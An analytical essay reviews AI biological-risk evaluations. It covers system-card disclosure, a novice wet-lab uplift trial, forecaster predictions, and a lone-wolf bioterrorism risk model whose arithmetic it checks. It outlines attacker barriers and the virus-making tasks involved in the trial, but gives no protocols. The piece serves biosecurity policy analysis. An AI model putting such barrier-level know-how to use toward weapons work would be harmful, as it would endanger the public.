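Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress, but OpenAI had used an easier format with a single right answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, had both models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Their Gemini example is less clear-cut because the experts had taken the virology test in the harder format. They added expert scores to Google's chart and found the model ahead of experts on three tests and roughly level on three more.

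All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the exercise can't show whether companies have taken it up. The three scorers accept that others might reasonably grade differently, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They had also picked companies that were already relatively open. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests and red teaming but gave no numbers. Official advice now overlaps with STREAM. Canada's innovation department (ISED), in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, tells evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and procedures.

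Righetti's GovAI page also features a paper on European disclosure rules, but he didn't write it. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that companies signing the code must describe any intended model behaviour that significantly affects serious risks, including how the model should handle conflicts between principles and instructions. They must also hand over the system prompts, or standing instructions, for all their own products that use the model.

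### Biological tests in the system cards of 2026

In 2024 Righetti's main complaint was that OpenAI had too little evidence to rule out its models giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI has since stopped ruling this out. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT Agent, which according to Fortune (2025) was its first product rated "high" for biological risk. OpenAI turned on the safeguards for that rating, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of "high". A year later it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as high, including the cheapest.

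Righetti had expected decision-makers to dismiss weak evidence, but here a company acted on it. However, a company gives up far less by adding safeguards than by pausing, and nobody has yet had to justify a pause with this sort of evidence.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. A model reaches its CB-1 threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its June card for Mythos 5 had already called the CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment" than before. OpenAI's 2024 statement about non-experts had no such caveat.

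The tests are harder too. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported automated tests, expert red teaming and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario.

Righetti had also objected that most of o1-preview's scores came from an unfinished version. OpenAI now attaches a dated change log to its cards, and in September 2026 used it to correct GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test after finding a set-up error. Readers can also check some claims against outside tests, because SecureBio publishes some of its assessments independently of the developers. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90 per cent for the best models, and correctly answered 99 per cent of safe ones. These figures measure safeguards, which still have no agreed pass mark, as Sudarshan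 and Righetti complained in their GovAI report.

Evaluators first ran short of tests at the novice level, and now they are running short at the expert level. A model's failure on a CB-2 test is reassuring only if the test is clearly easier than doing a rare specialist's job. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR knew of no new automated CB-2 test since an RNA-design task that Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Without new tests, evaluators rely more on trials with people, which are slow and expensive.

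Outsiders may also now find it harder to tell what result would have changed a company's conclusion. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic publishes that assessment in separate Risk Reports. An overall assessment can draw on more kinds of evidence than a threshold can, but it is harder for an outsider to prove wrong. Under STREAM's rules, a system card would get no points for anything the company puts only in a Risk Report.

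## From test results to estimates of risk

### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves techniques for making a virus. Half of them had AI models to help. The research group Active Site ran the trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors and gave METR as his affiliation. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which had no authority over the design but had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication.

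Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. All had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

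The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three. With so few successes, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

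Other results hint at a modest benefit. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis chosen after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern "a positive trend", which is fair, though the 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

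The models had looked much stronger on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI also raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent on tasks done entirely on a computer.

In the lab, the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes that novices have difficulty noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them. Participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task than those who used them less.

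The cell task is also relevant to Righetti's podcast argument with Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about tacit knowledge. She gave recognising healthy cells as her example, but more than half of the internet group kept their cells healthy without a teacher or AI. That knowledge seems easier to learn from videos than she suggested. The results fit her wider point better, since more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the three tasks.

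The trial was easier in most respects than the "gold standard" one Righetti had proposed in 2024. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory instead of having to buy their own equipment, and they did the stages as separate tasks, some of them simplified. But they had less time than the three months he had proposed. They had 39 four-hour sessions, about four full-time weeks in total, and weren't allowed to study at home.

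The AI group used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models of that generation. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. These models are now well over a year old, and there are good reasons to doubt that the result holds for models of late 2026. Newer models and specialised biology tools are most likely to fix computing errors, such as wrong DNA sequences. Clumsy handling and contaminated dishes will probably take longer to fix, unless models become good at watching people work and correcting them. People are also getting more practised at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and Anthropic and OpenAI now treat some of their models as possibly able to give novices meaningful help.

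### What forecasters expected

In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters predicted the trial's results. They expected 12 per cent of the internet group to succeed and 27 per cent of the AI group. Both forecasts were too high, and the expected gap of 15 points didn't appear. Their mistake matters because Righetti's estimates of risk rely partly on the same kind of judgement.

In a forecasting study published in July 2025, for example, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, whether deliberate or accidental. The median expert put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. They thought the chance would be 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, but only 0.4 per cent if governments also required companies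 to screen DNA orders and developers kept such models proprietary and hard to misuse.

Most of those forecasters thought that models would not reach this level until about 2030 or later, but o3 had already reached it by the time the study came out. The trial's forecasters, by contrast, overestimated how much models with such scores would help beginners. Because participants used o3, the trial's results give some reason to think that 1.5 per cent was too high for that generation of models. The trial is only a partial check, because that estimate also covered skilled people, whom the trial left out.

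### The lone-wolf model

Trials measure how much AI helps people in a laboratory, but governments want to know how many people might die. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti tries to use such results to estimate deaths from one threat, an individual or group of up to five who makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so his estimate is closer to a lower bound on biological risk from AI than to a total.

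He identifies three barriers that make such attacks very unlikely today, and for each he describes a result that would show AI had lowered it:

- Finding a virus that would spread. The warning sign would be an expert team designing one that most of a government-appointed panel thought comparable to COVID-19.
- Laboratory skill. Here it would be a randomised trial in which AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months.
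- Planning, which includes getting materials and avoiding detection. Graduates with AI would have to produce plans that a panel scored at 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

The 2025 wet-lab trial is the closest yet to the laboratory test. Based on its completion counts, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of his threshold, even on easier tasks.

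Righetti then multiplies six quantities to get expected deaths per year. The first four vary by education, and the arrows show how they change if AI crosses the laboratory and planning thresholds.

| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → about 1% |
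| O: share of those who would also succeed outside one | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: people per million who would try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The last two are the same for everyone. He puts E, the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, at 20 per cent, and D, the number of deaths if it does, at 2.5 million.

L depends partly on attackers' patience. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey that about half of would-be attackers give up whenever the time required doubles. The median forecaster gave a graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months and 7 per cent after a year, but few attackers would last a year. To raise the risk a lot, AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months.

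He ran the model 100,000 times, drawing the value of each quantity from a range. The estimated chance of an epidemic in a given year was 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. With AI help in laboratory work and planning, it rose to about 1.0 per cent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people find new viruses, the yearly chance would be 1.3 per cent and expected deaths would be 52,000 a year.

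Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1 per cent (0.01 to 1) to 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3), and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap.

The rise to 1.0 per cent depends heavily on side effects that no laboratory trial would measure. If the graduates' laboratory success rate rises from 1 to 11 per cent and nothing else changes, the model gives a yearly chance of a little under 0.5 per cent. The rest comes from Righetti's plausible guesses that AI would also double the PhDs' success rate, help people without science degrees, and lead more people to try.

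AI's help with planning does not directly raise the estimate. Righetti keeps O the same in both cases because he assumes that two effects cancel out. The few graduates who can make a virus today are unusually capable, so they would probably be good at planning too. With AI, less capable people would also succeed in the laboratory, but they would have AI to help them plan.

### Checking the arithmetic

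The figures in the report's summary table don't multiply out to its totals. The table describes O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the methods section defines it as the share who would succeed. If the table's label were right, nearly 280,000 people could make a virus without being caught or stopped, about three times the 89,000 Righetti reports. The summary also rounds L for people without science degrees from 0.05 up to 0.1 per cent, which doubles the size of that group.

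With the values from the methods section, the sum nearly works:

- Capable people: 19,500 PhDs, 52,000 graduates and 26,000 others, or 97,500 in all.
- Attacks: multiplying each group by its own R gives a 0.77 per cent chance per year. The PhDs account for three quarters of it.
- Epidemics: a fifth of 0.77 per cent is 0.15 per cent, the same as Righetti's figure.

A 0.15 per cent chance of 2.5 million deaths still gives about 3,800 deaths a year, almost twice the 2,000 he reports. This is probably because 2.5 million is an average and 2,000 is a median, the middle result of his simulations. A few enormous epidemics pull the average up but barely affect the median. His range for D is 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and with the skewed distribution he generally uses, its median would be about 1 million. That would give about 1,500 deaths a year, much closer to his total.

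The difference matters for policy because "expected deaths" normally means the average. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic in both cases, AI would add about 22,000 deaths a year, not 12,000.

### What the added risk is worth

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. He uses $8.75 million per death, an American government figure for how much it is worth spending to prevent one death, which gives $105 billion before rounding. He also lists a worldwide figure of $3 million, which would cut the total to $36 billion. His reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, or about $53 billion at the American value.

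He concludes that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines this as death or serious injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Twelve thousand deaths would meet the first criterion. The $100 billion doesn't meet the second, because it is too low and is a value placed on lives, not economic damage. His executive summary, however, gives the threshold as $100 billion.

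The two measures also differ, because OpenAI's definition describes a harm that happens, while Righetti's 12,000 is averaged over many years, most of which would have no attack. An epidemic of the kind he models would count as severe harm however unlikely it was. The definition sets no limit on likelihood, which a company needs when deciding whether to release a model.

Righetti thinks the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares this approach to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. He favors safeguards such as filtering out dangerous requests, removing hazardous material from training data, and limiting who can use the most capable systems. He also describes today's risk, without help from AI, as much smaller than other public health priorities.

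### The problem of false precision

Nobody has ever caused an epidemic this way, so there is no record to check the model against. Critics of this kind of analysis argue that a figure such as 0.15 per cent looks like a measurement but is a chain of opinions. Righetti discusses the problem at length, noting that experts with similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism, and that a forecaster can hardly learn to tell a one-in-1,000-year event from a one-in-10,000-year one.

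His own report partly supports the critics. R, the share of people who would try, is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the main model he gives science graduates a rate of 0.03 per million a year, or about one in 33 million. In an appendix he puts the rate for any given person at one in a billion, thirty times lower. An error may explain part of the gap. One of his comparisons is with plots to kill American presidents, which the main text puts at 32 per 400 million people per year and the appendix at one per 400 million. The appendix is right, since there were 32 plots in almost eighty years among an average of 175 million adults.

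If every group's R were thirty times lower, AI would raise the yearly chance sevenfold, from 0.005 to 0.035 per cent, and add about 400 deaths instead of 12,000. Cheap safeguards might well still be worthwhile, but the claim about severe harm would fail.

Righetti replies that decision-makers can't avoid these judgements. A company that releases an AI model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it has written down a number. A simple risk model with wide ranges lets other people see the assumptions and change them, and he published an interactive version so that they could. The risk model also shows where better evidence would help most. For example, trials can narrow the range for laboratory success, while intelligence agencies may know more than the public about how many people want to attempt an attack.

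This is a good defence of the method, since readers can find the thirtyfold gap only because he showed his working, but it is a weaker defence of the headline numbers. The reviewers' broad agreement with him adds little, because they had read a draft containing his estimates before they gave theirs. The forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues are a better check, since they hadn't seen his figures. On the closest comparable question, they put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to about 2 per cent, though they were also counting laboratory accidents.

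### Bomb plots and cybercrime

The bomb-plot report and the cybercrime estimate on Righetti's GovAI page had much more history to draw on. To judge how long attackers persist, even the lone-wolf report had to rely on 14 plots by lone attackers since 2001, most of them involving explosives. At least two thirds of those plots lasted three months, but only one lasted a year.

The cost of cybercrime is hard to estimate even though it happens every day. Righetti first put it at $10–100 billion a year, then publicly revised this to $30–300 billion. An attack tool that increased this cost by 10 per cent would therefore add $3–30 billion a year, rather than the $1–10 billion implied by his earlier estimate.
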